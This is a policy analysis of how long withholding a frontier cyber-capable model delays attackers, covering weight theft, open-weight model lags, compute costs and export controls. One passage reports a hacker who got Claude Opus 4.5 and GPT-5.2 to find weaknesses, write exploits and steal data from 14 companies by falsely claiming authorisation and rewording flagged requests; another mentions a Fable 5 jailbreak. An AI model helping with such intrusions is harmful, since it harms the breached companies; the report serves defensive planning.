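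The first two levels on their scale are good ordinary security, which most leading developers could put in place quickly. The third adds protection against dishonest employees and organised criminals, with measures such as background programmes for insiders and separated networks. The fourth and fifth are meant to protect against the most capable attackers. They require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and a company may need a government's help to achieve them.

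Weights are easier to guard than ideas because they are large and can stay in a few places. At two bytes per parameter, the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes. A company can keep a file that size on a few servers and watch for unusually large transfers. An important idea may fit into one sentence, and the researchers who use it have to know it.

A stolen idea is also less immediately useful to a criminal than stolen weights, because making a model from it still takes compute, data and skilled people. For a rival laboratory that has all three, the idea may be more valuable, because it will also improve the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stealing insights could save an adversary years of work. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

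The capability spreads less widely after a theft than after a public release, at least at first. A government that had stolen a model would have good reasons to keep the theft secret, and criminals would gain nothing until someone passed the model on to them. The developer might not know that the model had been stolen.

Unauthorised use of a hosted model is less serious than theft of its weights. A group reportedly gained access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, but a vendor's login doesn't give anyone the weights. The group could misuse the model until Anthropic cancelled the login, or save its answers for distillation.

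### Getting more out of a weaker model

An outsider may be able to reproduce the capability by improving an existing model after its main training, instead of building a new one. They can give the model software tools, train it further on the relevant task, or let it work for longer. Epoch AI lists an estimate that each such improvement usually matches the gain from using 5 to 30 times as much training compute. At g = 6, that corresponds to between 11 and 23 months of ordinary progress.

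Kaplan's figures show how much later training can improve a model. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text, but it scored 137, while o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason, scored 149. An outsider needs a model's weights to do this kind of further training, but anyone can connect a hosted model to tools without them.

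Repetition can also make up for a model's lack of skill. If a model succeeds in a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it succeeds at least once in n tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300. Repetition is particularly useful in hacking, where a computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, so nobody has to review the failed attempts.

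Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for Firefox in several hundred attempts, so a patient attacker could get something from it. But repetition can't fully replace a stronger model. If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. If the chance is 0.01%, the attacker needs about 30,000. These figures also assume that the tries are independent, which they aren't really. A model that fails on a difficult flaw because it doesn't understand the program will usually fail for the same reason the next time, and its few successes may all come from the easiest flaws.

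Withholding a new model doesn't close this route, because the outsider starts from a model that is already available. But the outsider has to pay for many tries where an approved user of the new model needs one or two. A hosted service may also notice someone who sends thousands of similar requests.

### Combining the routes

Followers can combine several routes, and the savings multiply. Suppose a laboratory has a tenth of the leader's compute. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year (g = 6), they alone would let the laboratory match the leader's model after about 15 months. In four months, roughly the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3, they would cut the requirement by a factor of only 1.8, and the laboratory would still need 5.5 times the compute it has. Distillation from public models, or one good improvement to the later stages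 of training, could plausibly cover most of that gap.

This calculation overstates the follower's savings because it counts some of them twice. The sixfold rate already includes some of the improvements that people make after the main training. A laboratory also needs time to collect data, run the training and fix problems, however little compute the final run takes. On the other hand, by the day of the announcement the follower already has its own previous model, and probably a better one half finished.

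All of this applies to organisations that can train a large model or at least retrain one. Most criminals can do neither and have to rely on a public service, an older model or a model that somebody else has released.

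## How far behind are the models that anyone can download?

How long criminals have to wait for a good enough open-weight model depends on the lag between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put this lag at three to seven months, but researchers tested different abilities and measured the lag differently.

### How to measure a lag

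The usual method is to take the best open-weight model's score on a set of tests and find when a closed model first scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026.

By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had published a better open-weight model in the 29 days since. The lag grows by one day every day until a better model comes out, and then it drops. Suppose open-weight models are three months behind when they come out, and a better one appears every four months. The lag then climbs from three months to seven before each drop and averages five, so someone could truthfully report three, five or seven months.

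The method also measures a gap that has already closed, and the next one may take longer to close. On 3 December the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A lag of 93 days doesn't mean that an open-weight model will reach that score within 93 days of Fable 5.2's release.

### General ability

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that, since January 2023, open-weight models had reached each level of the index an average of 3.5 months after closed ones, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it calculated, for each day of the year so far, the age of the closed models that the best open-weight model could match. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The second estimate is weak evidence that the gap was growing,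 because it used a different method and lies well inside the first one's interval.

The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch AI had instead required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the average lag would have been six months instead of four. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, just below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. The margin of error on each score was about ten points wide, so either model could have been better. A defender who wants to know when attackers might have a capability should use the four-month figure.

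Indices can give different lags even for past models. When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so by its measure there was no lag until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka's index puts the same Llama model 71 days behind. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* scores models relative to the best result of their era, and by that measure no open-weight model matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, until DeepSeek V3 seven months later.

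Another approach compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on this and estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models could complete was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead let them complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. For example, when a closed model can do a job that takes a person twelve hours, the best open-weight model can do one that takes about seven.

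The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning that uses photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. The lag in the ability that matters for a particular threat can therefore be longer or shorter than the lag on a general index.

### Hacking ability

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed comparison for hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does without its source code. The easiest needed some technical background but little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest needed more than ten years' experience. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of words that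 models read and write) per attempt.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. This four-month lag held at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from its short tasks because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Unlike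 real company networks, the simulated ones had no staff or software defending them.

AISI estimated from these results that the lag in hacking ability was 4 to 7 months. This was down from the 6 to 10 months it had found in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other companies, so the real costs may have been different. An attacker could run V4-Pro on a network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Extra tries would make up for some of the difference in skill, though V4-Pro did worse on the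 network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it came out.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. CAISI rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

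CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It assumes that each model has one level of ability, θ, that each task has one level of difficulty, δ, and that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model therefore solves half of the tasks that are exactly at its level. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the test results, which lets it compare models that were given different tests. On its published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% success rate to 91%. The drawback is that each model gets a single number, which can't show that a model is good at short tasks and poor at long ones.

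Epoch AI also has an index for hacking, built from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can develop exploits. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) uses it to compare GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, with earlier closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, both from April. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

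GLM-5.3 was roughly four months behind closed models when it was released. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, dates its release to August, and the first closed model to score 160 was Mythos Preview in April. The 6 to 7 months in Barry's title includes about two months after people could already download GLM-5.3, so it doesn't mean that open-weight models had fallen further behind since AISI's tests.

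| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | General | Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | A year or less |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Best available, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
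| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Several | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs | Several | About 7 months |
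| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, mostly exploits | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months, or roughly 4 at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days, or 64 at release |

### Why the numbers differ

AISI's two results for GLM-5.2 come from the same testers in the same month, yet one lag is almost three months longer than the other. The obvious difference between the tests is the length of the tasks. If a model completes each step of an attack 95% of the time, it gets through three steps in a row 86% of the time but through 32 steps only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, the figures are 97% and 72%. So two models that look almost equal on short tasks can be far apart on a long operation. A real break-in often takes many steps, so the longer lag is more relevant to attackers who want the model to work alone. An experienced hacker who only needs help with one step could benefit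 sooner.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest something like this happened in programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Tuning may not explain all of this, because good models all score near the top of an easy test. Epoch AI also thinks open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones.

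Testers may get less out of an open-weight model than a determined user would, which would make the lag look longer than it is. CAISI got 5% to 10% lower scores in mathematics when it left out a short instruction that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to improve the performance of the models it tested, and says it probably underestimated the open-weight ones slightly. An attacker could spend weeks getting better results from a downloaded model, or train it further on hacking.

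These two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either well enough to say whether they cancel out. For hacking, however, AISI and CAISI used largely different tests and both judged GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6, so a four-month lag on short tasks is fairly believable.

A single release can also change the lag. In December 2026 the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka found to be 177 days behind the closed frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If Moonshot had kept that model's weights private, the overall lag could have been almost twice as long. Earlier models varied about as much when they came out, from 95 days behind for Kimi K3 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo. The lag therefore depends partly on a few companies that could stop publishing their best models.

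### How soon did anyone match the April jump?

AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February. It warned that this result did not predict whether later open-weight models would match the bigger advances of April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

The warning was reasonable. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, they would have taken 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, reaching its level between March and June 2027. GLM-5.2 was well behind it on ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into exploits. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

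GLM-5.3 came much closer in August, only about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By 29 September, Anthropic's own researchers had concluded that the models the company had worried about had arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as strong at building complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview was.

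On Epoch AI's hacking index, however, GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview and only three above GPT-5.4. It was still the top open-weight model on the index in late October, so by this measure no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview after more than six months. The best closed models had reached 171 by then.

The lead therefore lasted four months or more than six, depending on how good a model attackers need. Some attacks may require everything Mythos Preview could do, but many need only a model that can write a working exploit for an ordinary flaw. Defenders can't assume that attackers will need the best model, so four months is the safer figure for planning.

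### Models that developers keep to themselves

All these lags start when a developer announces or releases a closed model, but the developer has the model earlier. If the count starts when Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, the lag to the public release of GLM-5.3 is between five and six months instead of about four. But Epoch AI found that early version close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability and well behind the version that Anthropic's partners received in April.

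Public indices can miss restricted models. Raschka compared open-weight models only with closed models that the public could use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI says its general figure may understate the true gap for the same reason.

Open-weight developers also have their models before anyone can download them. At the end of July, for example, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 but AISI was still waiting for the weights. So the lag between public releases could be longer or shorter than the real gap between the laboratories. For outside defenders, the head start begins when they get access, however long the developer has already had the model, and ends when attackers get something comparable. The first users of Mythos Preview got access on 7 April.

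### From download to home computer

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips, which are made for data centres. It chose a compressed version that needs half the memory but is still unsuitable for an ordinary home computer. It checked that the compression did not significantly lower the model's scores.

The lag is longer for people with only a home computer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best closed models within a year. This period starts when the closed model is released, so it includes the months before a large open-weight model appears.

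If hacking ability followed the same pattern, a model as good as Mythos Preview would run on a gaming computer by about April 2027. This is a guess, because Epoch AI measured general ability, and did so before the jump in April 2026. Small models may lag further behind in long attacks, where one mistake can undo hours of work. But an attacker who doesn't want to wait can rent data-centre chips by the hour.

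## Whom does scarce computing power hold back?

An attacker who rents chips by the hour can get a working model only if somebody has already trained one. Training a frontier model costs tens of thousands of times as much as running it for a day. A shortage of compute therefore affects a government, a criminal gang and a lone hacker very differently.

### What training and running cost

Developers rarely say what a frontier model cost to train, but rental prices allow a rough estimate. In April 2026, Interconnects estimated that 100 H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, cost about $10,000 a day to rent, or $100 each. At that price, a training run of 10^26 operations, which would take 100,000 H100s 29 days, would cost $290 million. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million in 2023.

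The true figure could be well below or above $290 million. Large customers pay less per chip, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. But including experiments and failed attempts, GPT-3 cost OpenAI about four times as much as its final training run. At that ratio, the whole project would cost more than $1 billion. Followers can spend far less, as DeepSeek did, but they still need a large cluster and people who know how to use it.

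Running a finished model is much cheaper than training it. Interconnects guessed that a model the size of Mythos Preview would need around 100 H100s, but warned readers not to treat the number as fact. At $10,000 a day, running them for almost 80 years would cost as much as the training run.

The biggest open-weight models are probably smaller than that. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). If each parameter takes one byte, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes and need at least 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That costs $3,500 a day, or about half as much if the user compresses the weights to half a byte per parameter. A real installation also needs some spare memory.

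Many attackers wouldn't need a whole installation, because hosting companies run open-weight models for many customers at once and charge each for what they use. That is how the British testers could attack a simulated company network with GLM-5.2 for about $46 a run. Some models don't need a data centre. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the smallest run on a personal device.

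### Who can train, and who can only run

| Who | Can they train a frontier model? | Can they run a large open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China | Yes, through their companies | Yes |
| Most other states | Only at great expense, and with chips from abroad | Yes |
| Companies with a leading AI laboratory | Yes | Yes |
| Other large companies | Seldom, though they can retrain an existing model | Yes |
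| Organised criminals | No | Yes, on rented chips |
| Individuals | No | By the hour, or a small model at home |

Withholding Claude Mythos Preview does little to hold back a government whose own companies can build something similar. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) writes that his main fear is authoritarian governments building stronger models than the US has and using them for military superiority or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether they publish the weights. Outsiders may not know how good those models are. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said it was "quite possible" that China privately had very good models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

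Governments without such companies can steal weights or start from published ones. Few cities could have paid to train Alibaba's Qwen, but Lawfare reported that the city government of Rio de Janeiro used it to build a model of its own, released in June 2026.

A successful ransomware gang could probably afford $10,000 a day for a few weeks to run a model. Training one would take more money, and the gang would also have to hire experienced engineers and rent tens of thousands of chips from one of the few companies that have so many in one place, without the company asking what they were for.

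Individuals have the least money to spend on computing power, but they haven't needed to spend much. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS later studied his files. He gave the models vague instructions, and Claude found likely weaknesses, wrote exploits and collected data. He told the models that the companies had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and carried on.

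This hacker used hosted models, so a shortage of chips never affected him. Uren thinks Qwen 3.6, running on the hacker's own computer, could now do the same work. If he is right, a lack of compute no longer keeps individuals from ordinary hacking. But Uren wrote in June that attackers could not yet ask an open-weight model to carry out a whole campaign by itself. For attacks that need a model as good as Mythos Preview, small operators still depended on somebody else to train and publish one.

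### Why one publisher is enough

Suppose developer i matches a withheld model after t_i months and publishes the weights w_i months later, where w_i is infinite for a developer that never publishes. Everyone who can't train a model of their own waits

T = min(t_i + w_i) months,

where the minimum is over all developers. A leak counts as publication.

For example, suppose five developers can match the model after 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 months, and only those that take 4 and 9 months publish their weights as soon as they match it. Criminals then wait four months, because the two faster developers keep their weights private. If the developer that takes four months also keeps its weights private, the wait rises to nine months.

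GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in about four months. Without a publisher, a gang would wait far longer. With $1 million, it could afford to train the $290 million model only once the price had fallen by a factor of 290. That would take about two years and eight months if better methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year and chips keep getting cheaper at their past rate, or almost four years if methods improve only threefold a year. The gang would also need the data and the engineers.

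Whether a capability stays restricted depends on how many developers can build it, as well as how willing each one is to publish. If each has an independent 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five developers and 88% with twenty. GPT-3 stayed out of reach for about two years partly because few organisations could train a copy.

Developers have several reasons to give away expensive models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists international prestige and the chance to undercut American companies' revenue. It also notes that distillation and efficient designs make Chinese models cheaper to train. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, which advises the US Congress, reports that in March 2026 most Chinese laboratories published their models' weights. It argues that wide adoption helps developers improve their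 models, which brings in more users.

The shortage of chips may encourage companies to publish their models' weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to having less compute than the US. A company without enough chips to serve all its potential customers loses less income by letting them run the model elsewhere.

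That could change as training gets more expensive. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an April report by the publication ChinaTalk that several Chinese laboratories had begun to keep their newest weights private. The report concluded that they would not be able to afford to train expensive models and then give them away.

### An atomic bomb from public sources

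In spring 1964, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, assigned two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb without any secret information. Both had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because analysts were wondering which countries would get the bomb next.

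The National Security Archive (2025) reconstructed what happened from declassified files. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and anything in the open literature. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. They finished their design in December 1966 after about three person-years of work. Following a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, a weapons designer told Dobson that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima.

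Nuclear Museum notes that two reviewers at Livermore, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, found that the laboratory's more detailed calculations disagreed with the physicists' own. Government censors have blacked out so much of the critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the disagreement was. The physicists were also in the top quarter of American PhDs in their field. They never had to build anything, and building takes practical skills that are hard to learn from books. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a small, able team could work out most of a design that governments were trying to keep secret.

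Getting the plutonium would have been much harder. The final report assumed a country that wanted five to ten bombs a year. To make 50 kilograms of plutonium, the country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, which would typically cost $60 million. Running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. The National Security Archive still regards access to such material as the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

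Until somebody publishes a trained model, chips limit who can have one much as plutonium limits who can have a bomb. Methods leak out or get rediscovered, as the design of the bomb did, but a training run needs a large, expensive installation that few can build. After publication the comparison mostly fails, because every bomb uses up another 5 to 10 kilograms of plutonium. A trained model is a file, which anyone who has it can copy for almost nothing and share without giving up their own.

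Chips are also much easier to get than plutonium. Companies sell them by the million for ordinary business, and customers can rent access to them from another continent. The computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling as methods improve, whereas a bomb always needs some minimum amount of plutonium.

The comparison still holds in part, because every copy of the model needs chips to run on. One installation can work on several targets at once, but an attacker with a hundred times as many chips can attack roughly a hundred times as many targets. Even if the weights were free to everyone, a government could use the same model on a scale that a lone hacker could not afford.

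### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order restricting foreign access to two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the Commerce Department now required a licence to export the models to any foreign person, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, for Americans as well.

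Lawfare calls this the first time the US applied export controls to an AI model rather than the chips used to train it. The export was also unusual because the weights stayed on machines Anthropic controlled and users received only answers.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. It named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one model with the same level of ability. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing the finding down, but the technique sounds close to what programmers ask of such models every day.

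The company didn't object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for using that power. It argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. Z.ai advertised it as a model that customers in any country could run on their own hardware. Lawfare treats the release as a response to the directive, as it does Rio's model and one from the Japanese company Sakana, which promised freedom from export controls. The directive may have influenced the advertising, but training a large model takes much longer than a day, and the closeness of the dates is no evidence that the directive caused the release.

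GLM-5.2 also could not replace Mythos 5. Axios reported that it had impressed people in Silicon Valley, and that some compared its ability to work as an agent with that of Claude Opus 4.8. The government testers later judged its hacking ability to be about equal to that of Opus 4.6, a model from February. A foreign company that had lost its programming assistant could switch to GLM-5.2 fairly easily, but a security team that relied on Mythos 5 would have noticed the difference.

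More than a week after the order, the administration was still debating how to let Anthropic release the models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) listed erratic, improvised decisions about access as one obstacle to selling American AI to allies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, which let Anthropic start restoring access. By 9 July, FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) was reporting that China might impose export controls on its own models.

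### Where governments can still intervene

#### Chip exports

The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. These controls delay attackers indirectly, by slowing down the developers most likely to publish their models' weights. If the controls halve a Chinese laboratory's compute, and compute is its only constraint, the laboratory has to wait until better methods halve the compute it needs. That takes about five months if methods improve sixfold a year and eight months if they improve threefold. Anyone waiting to use the laboratory's weights is delayed by the same amount.

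That is a large effect compared with a lag of four months, but the actual effect is probably smaller. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but that Chinese rivals are finding ways around the controls. Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time but doubts that they can still determine who leads. If a lack of chips also leads laboratories to publish, the controls could both increase t_i and make w_i finite for more developers.

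Chip controls can do little to stop someone from running a model, because a shipment of 35 processors is easy to hide and a buyer who can't import them can rent them.

#### Cloud computing

Companies that rent out chips could notice an unknown customer training a frontier model, because so few customers need 100,000 processors for a month. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments concentrate on the largest users of compute, where dangerous capabilities tend to appear first, and say that this can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. Rental companies would struggle to spot someone using a downloaded model for crime, because thousands of ordinary businesses also rent a few dozen chips and the companies may not be able to see what customers do with them. Identity checks would deter some criminals, but others would use a stolen identity or find a company that doesn't check.

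#### Websites that host weights

Most people get open weights from a few large websites, and a government could order those sites to remove a model. A 2.8-terabyte model takes a little over six hours to download at one gigabit a second, so many people would probably have copies to pass on by the time an order arrived. Removal might still put off casual users.

In July 2026, US officials were considering a narrower measure, a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. More than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against banning open weights, and OpenAI joined them a few days later, CEPA reports. Amodei also opposed such bans, saying they would not address his most serious security concerns. A ban would mainly affect businesses that obey the law, while attackers would keep using the models.

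#### The decision to publish

A developer or its government can keep the weights private, the only one of these measures that leaves criminals with nothing to download. In July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source" and called for laws and early-warning systems to keep AI secure.

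In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse such as software that writes and modifies malware by itself, AsiaOne reports. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which cites the ministry's text, a developer would need a licence to export a model if its training took at least 10^26 operations, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's top ten in public evaluations. Kimi K3 is over the parameter limit. The ranking rule matters because an efficient developer could build an excellent model while staying under the other two limits.

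The draft exempts hosted services and technology that is already public. It doesn't exempt new open-weight releases, but the ministry lists them among the cases that could get a licence automatically. Beijing could therefore block a release, though it might not do so. By contrast, an American rule from January 2025, which Washington dropped that May, controlled the weights of advanced models unless their developer published them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave countries a reason to favour open models.

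The draft's separate rules on hacking would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It is hard to see how officials would apply the restriction to a general model that learned to find vulnerabilities by getting better at programming.

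CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October, describes the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. Developers had to register exports of the listed technologies from the day the draft appeared, and the Chinese company MiniMax said on 23 October that it had registered some open releases. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

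If Chinese developers stopped publishing, criminals would have to wait for the next developer willing to publish. In early December that would have been Amazon, whose Ergo model lagged about twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Hedlin wants the US to develop more open-weight models and make them safer. Better American open-weight models would shorten the wait again, unless their developers found safeguards that people couldn't remove by retraining.

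## What can defenders do with the delay?

Restricting a model gives defenders time before attackers get something comparable. How much that time helps depends on what defenders do with it, since the restriction itself doesn't repair any software. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both gave defenders access to their best hacking models and published some of the results. Defenders found flaws quickly but were slow to fix them. Releasing a fix can even leave users who haven't installed it worse off, because it shows attackers where to look.

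### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare for it.

Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards to models. She agrees that a single attack could be catastrophic, but objects that containment gets harder every year because a model able to help a novice attack a power grid keeps getting cheaper to build. If nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium, she argues, anyone with enough land would eventually come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

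She still favours modest delays, and sees two ways to lengthen a buffer: pushing back the date when a capability becomes widely available, and recognising earlier that it is coming. Suppose a laboratory announces a capability in April and an open-weight model matches it in August. If tests had shown in January that the capability was coming, defenders would have had seven months instead of four.

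*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar case for adapting to AI as well as limiting what it can do, and defines resilience as the capacity to adapt. Some adaptations, such as software fixes, stop an attack from succeeding, while others, such as backups of hospital records, reduce the damage afterwards. Backups help whichever flaw the attacker used, including one that nobody else has found.

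Toner admits that a buffer may be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. Defenders also find it hard to plan around a buffer of unknown length. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as good as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came close in August. An organisation that planned to finish its repairs by early December, the earliest date in Anthropic's forecast, would have been at least three months late.

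### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

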